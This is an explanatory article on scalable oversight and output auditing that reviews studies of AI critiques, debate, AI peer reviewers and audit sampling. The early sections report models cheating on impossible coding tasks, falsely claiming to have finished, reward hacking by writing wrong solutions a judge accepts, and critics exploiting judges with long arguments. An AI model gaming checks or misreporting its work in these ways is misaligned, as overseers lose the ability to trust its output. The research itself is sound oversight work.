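Suppose overseers give the wrong verdict on a share *e* of outputs, whatever the quality of the work. They approve good work with probability 1 − *e* and bad work with probability *e*, so good work has an advantage of 1 − 2*e*. If 20% of verdicts are wrong, the advantage is 0.6, compared with 1 when there are no errors. The developer needs more data, but training still pushes the system towards good work. Wu swapped preference labels at random and measured the average gap between a reward model's scores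 for preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model, and 33% for a larger one.

Consistent mistakes can change which behaviour earns the most approval. Suppose the overseers from the example approve 95% of good work. If a system attempted a hard task with a sound method that succeeds half the time and otherwise fails flagrantly, they would approve its work 50% of the time. If it always produced a subtle failure instead, they would approve 60% of its work, so training would favour the subtle failure. The sound method would have to succeed on more than 61% of tasks to earn more approval. As with the polished wrong answers that most raters prefer, collecting more verdicts would not help.

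In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. They argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not, so checking colleagues' work may not prepare reviewers well to find them. They cite tests in which current models were given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. The testers could recognise this because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures do not show that training on human approval caused the behaviour.

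A more direct demonstration uses an AI judge in place of a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model approved its solution. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell, a decline that a developer without the correct answers would not have seen. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which researchers call reward hacking.

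Training can also work when many of the labels are wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted, though a Llama model seemed to learn the wrong answers nearly as easily as the right ones. The wrong answers were plausible, but the researchers chose at random which questions had them, so no single trick would have earned extra reward across the whole set, as polished writing might with human overseers.

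### AI critiques

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a very simple one, in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard questions. People did substantially better with the assistant than without it, and better than the assistant did alone.

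An aid is most valuable if it helps overseers catch subtle failures. In the example above, catching every flagrant failure would remove only 5 of the better system's 95 misses. Raising the catch rate for subtle failures from 40% to 60% would remove 30.

An AI critique might do this because it points to a possible flaw, which the overseer then has to check rather than find. Most reviewers of the holiday-leave program missed that it accepted negative numbers. But if they had read in a comment that a request for −5 days adds five days to the balance, they could have checked it in seconds.

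In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. Critiques will therefore keep helping only if models get better at criticising at least as fast as their mistakes get harder to spot.

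OpenAI then tested critiques on harder material in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. AI critics caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find, and more severe on average, than bugs contractors had caught in ordinary work. This is good evidence that critics can find failures that people miss, at least in short pieces of code.

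The AI critics also reported bugs that did not exist, and the versions that caught more real bugs tended to report more false ones. When people edited the AI critiques, the resulting reviews were more thorough than reviews people wrote alone and contained fewer false bugs than the unedited critiques.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics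 may introduce new consistent biases into the labels, which could make training worse even if people catch more bugs.

Other kinds of AI help have done less for subtle failures. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about. Seeing the model's suggested answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Shi and colleagues found no overall benefit from candidate answers. Unlike a suggested answer, which people can simply accept, a good critique gives them something to check.

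Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who read a log of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A display like this saves time, but the added confidence could make people check less carefully even though they still miss errors.

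How the overseer uses a critique also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with AI judges on code and logic problems. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model then judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings, cutting the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points without making the judge reject many more correct ones. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's opinion. With only five pairings, it is hard to tell which of these conditions matters more.

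### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train systems that people cannot supervise directly. Each debater earns a reward for winning, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that a flaw is easier to confirm once someone points it out, and that defending a false claim is harder than refuting it. If both assumptions hold, the debate makes subtle failures obvious to the judge before the judge decides.

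Recchia and colleagues describe cases where this assumption could fail. A system might identify the right answer from patterns it cannot put into words, and lose to an opponent whose answer is easier to defend. A debater might make a long argument containing a mistake that even a stronger opponent cannot find. Both problems seem more likely on hard questions, where people need the most help.

Early experiments found the clearest gains when debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. The results were weaker when the judge already had all the evidence, which is closer to a code reviewer's position. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' study also had all the evidence, and further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement had no measurable effect on them.

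A recent experiment with human judges is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

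Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, so debate helped people whose unaided judgement was no better than guessing. They were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The same debates had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. To train on millions of debates, developers would need AI judges, so these results matter even if debate works well with human judges.

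Debate can also reward persuasion unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic such as technical jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect.

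The researchers kept only tactics that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But training would select tactics in much the same way, since debaters would learn to repeat whatever had won before. The study did not test debates in which both sides use the tactics, where some of the effects might cancel out.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate during training by adding a critic that was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge stayed much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the system's accuracy no longer fell after its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the answer key instead reached 77.3%. Debate therefore helped most by preventing the later decline, which a developer without an answer key could not have seen.

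This worked only when the critiques had a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words, but they think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. A word limit addresses a weakness they had noticed, but it can also prevent the critic from explaining a complicated mistake.

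### AI checkers and a hundred planted errors

A developer can also have AI systems look for failures and report what they find to a person. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

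All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. The deletion left no faulty sentence to find, just as a missing check in code leaves no faulty line. But without the statement, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the AI systems flagged it.

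These figures don't measure how often the AI systems would catch errors in ordinary papers. The systems found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first version of the test, so he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text. He ran the systems between March and June 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

If the eleven systems in the main results had missed errors independently, any given error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping all of them. Seven out of 100 did, so the systems clearly tend to miss some of the same errors. Different systems combined still found many more errors than the best one alone, although running the same model three times did not help.

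Combining systems also gives people a lot to check. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven systems made more than 3,600 in total, though many probably overlap. Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. If people have to judge all these comments, they may dismiss a real problem because it looks like another false alarm.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 subtle, clear or blatant errors in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The strongest AI systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, and nearly every system caught more as the errors became more blatant. To check for false alarms, the researchers had an AI panel judge the systems' comments on the original papers. For most systems, the panel judged fewer than 10% of comments to be clearly false, but among comments on mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics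 and 67% in machine learning.

Each of the three levels in this test reflects both how visible an error is and how serious it is. A subtle error might be a typo or a small change to a number, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. The results therefore do not show how well AI systems catch subtle errors that would overturn a paper's conclusions.

One result shows how a checker can find errors that people would easily miss. To notice that a paper misreports an earlier study, a reviewer usually has to open the earlier study. One system, Skepthical, was always required to do this, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. The coding agent Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Requiring the check made no difference on the machine-learning papers, perhaps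 because the models already knew that literature.

Failures to notice omissions may be harder to fix. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges often failed to notice when a clinical note left something out. The paper tested five kinds of remedy, including changing the instructions and collecting several votes. Each changed how readily the judge reported omissions, but none made it much better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. In the noisy-judge model, the remedies moved the cutoff but did little to reduce *s*.

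The paper cites an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians did not show this weakness. They caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. People might therefore help AI checkers catch omissions, but the comparison is weak because the two studies used different tasks.

The way developers combine AI checkers also affects which errors they catch. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small language models gave the right verdict 89.61% of the time, barely above the 89.55% of the best single model. These panels decided by majority vote, which discards an error that only one member notices. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it, which keeps errors that only one system notices but also keeps every false alarm.

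### When the overseer falls further behind

As AI systems become more capable, their overseers may fall further behind. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this with games in which a weaker AI model tries to stop a stronger one from deceiving it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An overseer whose rating in the game is 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. But a 400-point gap in general ability may correspond to a smaller gap in a particular game.

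Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps works 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time. They estimated that, with the best number of steps, oversight across a general gap of 400 points would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% in a game about finding hidden malicious code. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

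Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge. That might change with training, since the debaters in this study had only followed instructions and not practised against a judge. All the overseers were AI models, and Engels and colleagues note that the malicious code would often have been obvious to people. The results are therefore better evidence that oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows than they are evidence of how often human oversight would fail.

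### Training on the easy cases

Developers could also train a system only on cases that people judge well, and rely on it to apply what it learned to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. If it works, the 95% catch rate on flagrant failures matters much more than the 40% on subtle ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including the school grade a question was written for. Labels for hard questions also cost more and contain more mistakes, so a developer may do better to collect labels for easy questions even when performance on hard ones matters most.

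In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun and colleagues used easy tasks to train an evaluator, a model that scores solutions, and then used its scores to choose or reward solutions to harder tasks. This sometimes worked better than training on tasks of every difficulty. The method suits oversight because the ability to recognise a good solution may carry over to hard tasks more easily than the ability to produce one. It assumes that people label the easy tasks well.

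Later tests have been less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used thousands of AI models' past answers to sort the questions in six test sets into ten levels of difficulty. They trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than before training. The new levels had little relation to human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, so some of the questions that earlier studies called hard may have been easy for the models.

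The training method could explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method tested except plain imitation. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained with rewards on easier problems did not improve on harder ones, so changing the method does not always help.

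Even consistent success on these tests would not show that the approach works for hidden failures. A hard exam question needs more knowledge or more steps, but a right answer is still one that matches the answer key. A subtle failure is work that looks right but is wrong. On the cases that people judge well, looking right and being right nearly always go together, so a system could learn to approve either what is correct or what looks correct to people. Both rules fit the training labels equally well and give different verdicts only on cases like the function that ignored refunds.

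In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether misleading features can interfere in this way. They gave a model pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and added a distraction to one solution at random, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with it. Methods that had worked on the original problems did worse, especially when the distraction was prominent. With political statements, most methods identified which side a statement favoured, even when the task was to say whether it was true.

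None of the methods they tried worked reliably, but their version of easy-to-hard training was very limited. They looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separated true from false statements about which of two numbers was larger. A developer would use a much wider range of easy cases, which might rule out more wrong patterns. But those cases could not rule out the pattern "looks correct to people" unless they included some convincing work that the developer knew to be wrong. Developers could plant such failures, as Litvak did, but only kinds that somebody had thought of.

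## Where to spend a limited number of audits

People can check only a small share of what an AI system produces, so they must choose which outputs to audit. Many organisations can guide this choice with a score, such as a classifier's estimate of how likely each output is to be a failure. An auditor can use the score to divide the outputs into strata, which are groups with similar scores, and draw a separate sample from each. The right number of reviews for each stratum depends on the purpose of the audit.

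### What the audit is for

Suppose a system has produced 10,000 outputs, and a classifier's scores divide them into three strata. The auditor is limited to 300 reviews. Assume for now that the reviewers never make mistakes.

| Stratum | Outputs | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| Middle scores | 1,500 | 30% | 450 |
| High scores | 500 | 95% | 475 |

An auditor who wants to catch failures before they reach users should start with the highest-scoring outputs. On average, 300 reviews there would find 285 failures, compared with 90 in the middle stratum and 30 in a random sample of all outputs.

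This assumes that high-scoring outputs would otherwise go through. If the system already blocks them, 300 reviews of blocked outputs would release only 15 acceptable ones, while the same number of reviews in the middle stratum would still stop 90 failures. Severity also matters, because a review in the low stratum would prevent as much harm on average as one in the middle if each low-stratum failure did 30 times as much harm.

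Middle scores are also the usual choice for improving the classifier, because it learns little from a label it could already predict. This way of choosing training examples, known as active learning, gives the classifier no labels for its confident mistakes, such as the 80 failures with low scores. Reviewers are also most likely to mislabel outputs with middle scores, and wrong labels did the most damage on close cases in Wu's experiment with swapped preference labels.

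Estimating the overall failure rate requires a different sample. The rate is 95% among high-scoring outputs and 30% among middle-scoring ones, but neither figure can be used to estimate the rate among the 8,000 low-scoring outputs. A random sample of all 10,000 outputs would give the true rate, 10.05%, on average. With 300 reviews, the standard error (roughly, the estimate's typical distance from the true rate) would be about 1.7 percentage points.

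### Dividing the reviews between strata

Sampling each stratum separately can give a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. The most precise division is Neyman allocation, which Zuev explains in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation* (2013). For a stratum with *N* outputs and failure rate *p*, the number of reviews should be proportional to

*N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The square root measures how much outputs in the stratum vary. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them are failures and approaches zero when nearly all or nearly none are, because another review would then almost always give the same result.

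| Stratum | *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) | Reviews | Outputs per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 796 | 150 | 53 |
| Middle scores | 687 | 130 | 12 |
| High scores | 109 | 20 | 25 |

A middle-scoring output is more than four times as likely to get a review as a low-scoring one. The low stratum still takes half of the reviews, because it contains 80% of the outputs and a small error in its estimated failure rate has a large effect on the total.

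To estimate the overall rate, the auditor multiplies each stratum's measured rate by its share of the outputs and adds up the results. The standard error falls to about 0.9 percentage points. A simple random sample would need more than 1,000 reviews to do as well.

The formula uses the failure rates that the audit is meant to measure, so the auditor has to guess them from a small pilot or an earlier audit. The guesses can be rough. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper in Statistics Canada's journal, proves that precision changes little near the best compromise between Neyman allocation and sampling every stratum at the same rate. In the example, an allocation halfway between the two would raise the standard error only from 0.92 to 0.97 points.

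Guessing that a stratum has no failures is dangerous, because the formula would then give it no reviews. An auditor could easily get that impression, since even with 150 reviews in the low stratum, there is a 22% chance of finding no failures. Finding none is also compatible with a failure rate of 2%, or 160 failures among the 8,000 outputs.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose that reviewers are right about 65% of middle outputs, whether the output is a failure or acceptable. This is close to the 62.5% that unaided committees managed in Shi and colleagues' tests. The reviewers will flag 65% of the failures and 35% of the acceptable outputs, so the measured failure rate will be

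0.65 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.44.

The true rate is 30%. More reviews would not reduce this bias, and would only make the auditor more certain of the wrong figure.

In the low stratum, reviewers might be 95% accurate because most of the outputs are plainly fine. Yet they would measure a failure rate of 5.9%, nearly six times the true 1%. Acceptable outputs are so common that a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more flags than the real failures do, and only about one flag in six would be correct.

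If reviewers are also 95% accurate in the high stratum, the overall measured rate is 15.8% instead of 10.05%. The low stratum adds 392 failures that do not exist, and the middle stratum adds a net 210. Most of the bias therefore comes from the low stratum, even though reviewers are rarely wrong there.

An auditor who knows the reviewers' accuracy can correct for it. The measured rate is the catch rate times the true rate, plus the false-alarm rate times the share of acceptable outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

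true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

For the middle stratum, this is (0.44 − 0.35)/(0.65 − 0.35), or 30%. For the low stratum, it is (0.059 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 1%.

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate much less precise. Dividing by 0.30 multiplies every chance error in the middle stratum by 3.3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance grows with the inverse square of that denominator. With 130 reviews, a 95% confidence interval for the middle stratum's rate would run from about 2% to 58%, and the standard error of the overall failure rate would rise from 0.9 to about 2.8 points. Even if these reviewers checked all 1,500 middle outputs once, the corrected estimate would be slightly less precise than one from 130 error-free reviews.

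These figures also depend on the auditor knowing the reviewers' accuracy exactly. In the middle stratum, an auditor who thought it was 70% would get a corrected rate of 35%, and one who thought it was 60% would get 20%. In the low stratum, assuming 96% accuracy would double the estimate to 2.1%, and assuming 94% would make it slightly negative.

The auditor can measure accuracy with a calibration set of outputs that have both a reviewer's verdict and a trusted answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that a judge close to chance needs a much larger calibration set than an accurate judge does before the correction is worth making. The calibration set need not contain the same proportion of failures as the audit, but its failures and its acceptable outputs must each be as hard to judge as those in the audit.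 Each stratum therefore needs its own accuracy figures. If the auditor applied an accuracy of 95%, measured on clear cases, to the middle stratum, the formula would turn 44% into 43%.

Each AI system also needs its own accuracy figures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that using one set of figures for two systems can bias a comparison between them. Suppose a newer system also fails on 30% of middle outputs, but its failures are subtler and reviewers catch only 55% of them. The measured rate would fall to 41%, and a correction based on the old catch rate would turn this into 20%. The newer system would seem to have a third fewer failures than the older one, although it has just as many.

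### Getting a reliable verdict on middle outputs

Review is most useful in the middle stratum, where approving or rejecting everything would cause many mistakes, but a single reviewer is also least reliable there. Of 300 middle outputs, 90 are failures, so approving them all would result in 90 wrong decisions. Reviewers who are right 65% of the time would make 105. They would stop about 59 failures but also reject about 74 acceptable outputs. Review is still worthwhile if approving a failure is more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting an acceptable output.

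A panel can do better. If three reviewers judge independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.718.

The panel would be right about 72% of the time, which would reduce the wrong decisions from 105 to 85 but require three times as many reviews. Five reviewers would reach 76% accuracy, and reaching 90% would take 17.

Adding reviewers helps less when they share blind spots. Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time on half of the middle outputs and 40% of the time on the other half, which might contain well-hidden failures and harmless outputs that look suspicious. Each reviewer's average accuracy is still 65%, but a panel of three reaches only 66%, because it is right 97% of the time on the easier half and 35% on the harder half. A panel of seven would do slightly worse than one reviewer, because the majority of a larger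 panel is wrong more often on outputs that most reviewers misjudge.

Panels are also an inefficient way to estimate a failure rate. Reviewing three different outputs once each gives a more precise corrected estimate than reviewing one output three times. An auditor should use panels to decide what happens to particular outputs, as Reddit moderators might for disputed posts, and review many outputs once each when only the rate matters.

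Specialists can be better value for both purposes. A specialist who is 85% accurate on middle outputs would make 45 wrong decisions out of 300. For estimating the rate, one specialist review gives as much information as nearly six ordinary reviews, because correcting for reviewer error magnifies chance errors much less. Expertise does not always help this much, though. In Elmore and colleagues' breast study, recognised experts did only slightly better than other pathologists.

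More time probably helps most when reviewers can use it to collect evidence, for example by running the code or opening the patient's original record. Looking again at the same material may not be enough. In an experiment by Braz and colleagues, most of the programmers who overlooked a missing input check overlooked it again after learning that the code had a vulnerability.

Planted test items measure how accurate the reviewers are, though they don't show whether any real output was a failure. With a hundred planted failures, an auditor could estimate the catch rate to within a few percentage points, at least for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. Planted items are less useful for correcting an estimate of a very low failure rate, because that correction depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. To estimate a 5% false-alarm rate with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage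 point, the auditor would need about 7,600 outputs known to be acceptable.

In the low stratum, it takes less work to have a specialist check every flag. The 150 reviews would produce only about nine flags, and the specialist could dismiss the false ones. Reviewers would still miss one in 20 failures, but this hardly changes a rate of 1%. This approach would not work in the middle stratum, where reviewers miss 35% of failures. Even a specialist who made no mistakes would find a failure rate of 19.5% instead of 30% by checking only the flagged outputs.

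Every stratum should also get some random reviews, whatever the main aim of the audit, because a model can be confident in a wrong score, as Claude Sonnet was for some of the unsafe household tasks in Shi and colleagues' study. Suppose 40 outputs in the low stratum share a new kind of failure. An auditor who reviewed only middle outputs would miss them all, but a random sample of 150 would have a 53% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 600 would have a 95% chance.

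None of these methods can settle a borderline case on which the specialists are evenly split. The auditor can report how many such cases there are and ask whoever wrote the rule to clarify it.

### Letting a model choose the sample

An auditor can give each output its own chance of review instead of dividing outputs into a few strata. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) introduced a method in which a model predicts the answer for every output, and the auditor is more likely to review outputs where the model is less certain.

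The final estimate starts with the model's predictions and corrects them with the reviews. Let *f* be the model's prediction for an item, *y* the reviewer's answer (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and π the item's chance of a review. A reviewed item contributes

*f* + (*y* − *f*)/π,

an unreviewed item contributes *f*, and the estimate is the average over all items. Suppose the model gives an output a 1% chance of being a failure, the auditor reviews such outputs with a chance of one in 50, and this one is a failure. It contributes 0.01 + 0.99 × 50, or about 50, because it also stands for similar outputs that nobody reviewed.

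If the reviewers are right, dividing by π makes the estimate right on average even when the model is poor, though a poor model makes the estimate noisier. The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the size of the model's expected error. In the earlier example, this rule is the same as Neyman allocation if the model predicts each stratum's true failure rate.

Nobody knows the model's errors in advance, so Zrnic and Candès use the uncertainty in its predictions as a substitute. For yes-or-no questions, they measure uncertainty as twice the probability of the less likely answer, which is 0.02 in the low stratum, 0.6 in the middle and 0.1 in the high one. Sampling in proportion to these numbers would put 243 of the 300 reviews in the middle stratum and 43 in the low one. In case the model is wrongly confident, Zrnic and Candès mix in some uniform sampling, which gives every item the same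 chance of review. A half-and-half mix, their default when the model learns as reviews come in, would give about 142 reviews to the low stratum, 144 to the middle and 14 to the high one, which is close to the Neyman allocation.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on survey answers, census records and protein data. It needed 70% to 85% fewer labels than a simple random sample to reach the same precision. Part of that reduction came from using predictions. Compared with a method that used the same predictions but chose items uniformly, it needed about 20% to 25% fewer labels on the survey and protein data and more than 60% fewer on the census data. When they trained the survey model on only ten answers and did not update it, choosing items by uncertainty was worse than choosing uniformly.

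Overconfidence is the main danger when a model's uncertainty determines which items are audited. If the model is wrong about an item but almost certain, the item is very unlikely to be reviewed, yet it will change the estimate enormously if it is. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found that sampling by GPT-4o's stated confidence often gave wide confidence intervals for estimates of political bias, politeness or misinformation in texts. They therefore estimate how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors and move towards uniform sampling when it predicts them badly. With enough data, the result is never less precise than either method alone. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning from data how to convert uncertainty scores into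 review probabilities.

A recent evaluation of a commercial search tool shows how much a few reviews can matter when a score looks normal. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested their own company's product, which lets AI systems search scientific papers. An AI system answered 179 medical questions twice, once with ordinary web search and once with the product added. The answers written with the product added stated 10.0 percentage points more of the required facts, as scored by an AI judge (95% interval 5.8 to 14.2).

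Three experts then labelled the answers to a sample of the questions, and Dorm and Vesterbacka used these labels to correct the judge's figure. The corrected gain was 15.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.9 to 33.0, so it no longer ruled out the possibility that the product made no difference. The interval was so wide because the experts had labelled only two of the 88 questions on which the judge scored both answers equally. If the two counted equally, each stood for 44 questions. If an expert had then found that the product's answer to one of them stated one more fact out of three, the overall estimate would have moved by about eight points, nearly as much as the gain the judge had reported.

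More labels in that group would have narrowed the interval, but the experts were not a fully reliable reference either. Their agreement on whether an answer stated a fact was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Dorm and Vesterbacka had decided beforehand to require 0.80 before calling the judge adequate, so they gave no verdict on it.

### Double reading for the highest-risk mammograms

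A Swedish trial used AI risk scores to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to screening in which an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.

In the AI group of *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest, so the extra readings went to the top of the scale rather than the middle. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or above.

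| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The first four rows, including the 44.2% reduction in readings, come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The number of cancers that appeared between screenings comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The catch rate, which counts those cancers as misses, was significantly higher with AI support, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

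The number of cancers found between screenings was 12% lower with AI support, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The result did meet the trial's main goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The catch rate rose mostly because screening found 76 more cancers. Of these, 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some such cancers might never have caused harm.

Every mammogram in the standard group was read twice, so second readings cannot explain the improvement. It must have come from the AI system's scores and marks, or from how radiologists responded to them. Lång and colleagues had expected the scores to work partly through the prevalence effect, by making radiologists more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less suspicious of low-risk ones. Radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women whom the system placed in roughly the top 1% for risk, so they did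 not simply follow the score.

Giving the highest scores a second reading is consistent with the advice to favour the middle, and the figures for the first 40,000 women in the AI group show why.

| AI score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72 |

Even among mammograms with a score of 10, only one in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis. No group was close to certain to have cancer, so the highest-scoring group was also the most uncertain, as can happen when failures are rare. Neyman allocation would also favour this group, sampling it at nearly four times the rate of mammograms with a score of 8 or 9.

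Radiologists in both groups could also refer a doubtful mammogram to a meeting where two radiologists decided together, and they did so for just under 4% of women. The AI group therefore used the score to choose which mammograms got a second reading and the radiologists' doubts to choose which got a discussion. But the second radiologist could see the first one's decision, so the two readings were not independent, and the second probably added less than the panel arithmetic suggests.

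The trial does not show that second readings would be wasted on lower scores, because it did not compare different ways of allocating them. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of the same AI system, only about 45% of the cancers found between screenings had scored 10 at the previous screening, so more than half would have had just one reading under the Swedish procedure. A newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on those found between screenings.

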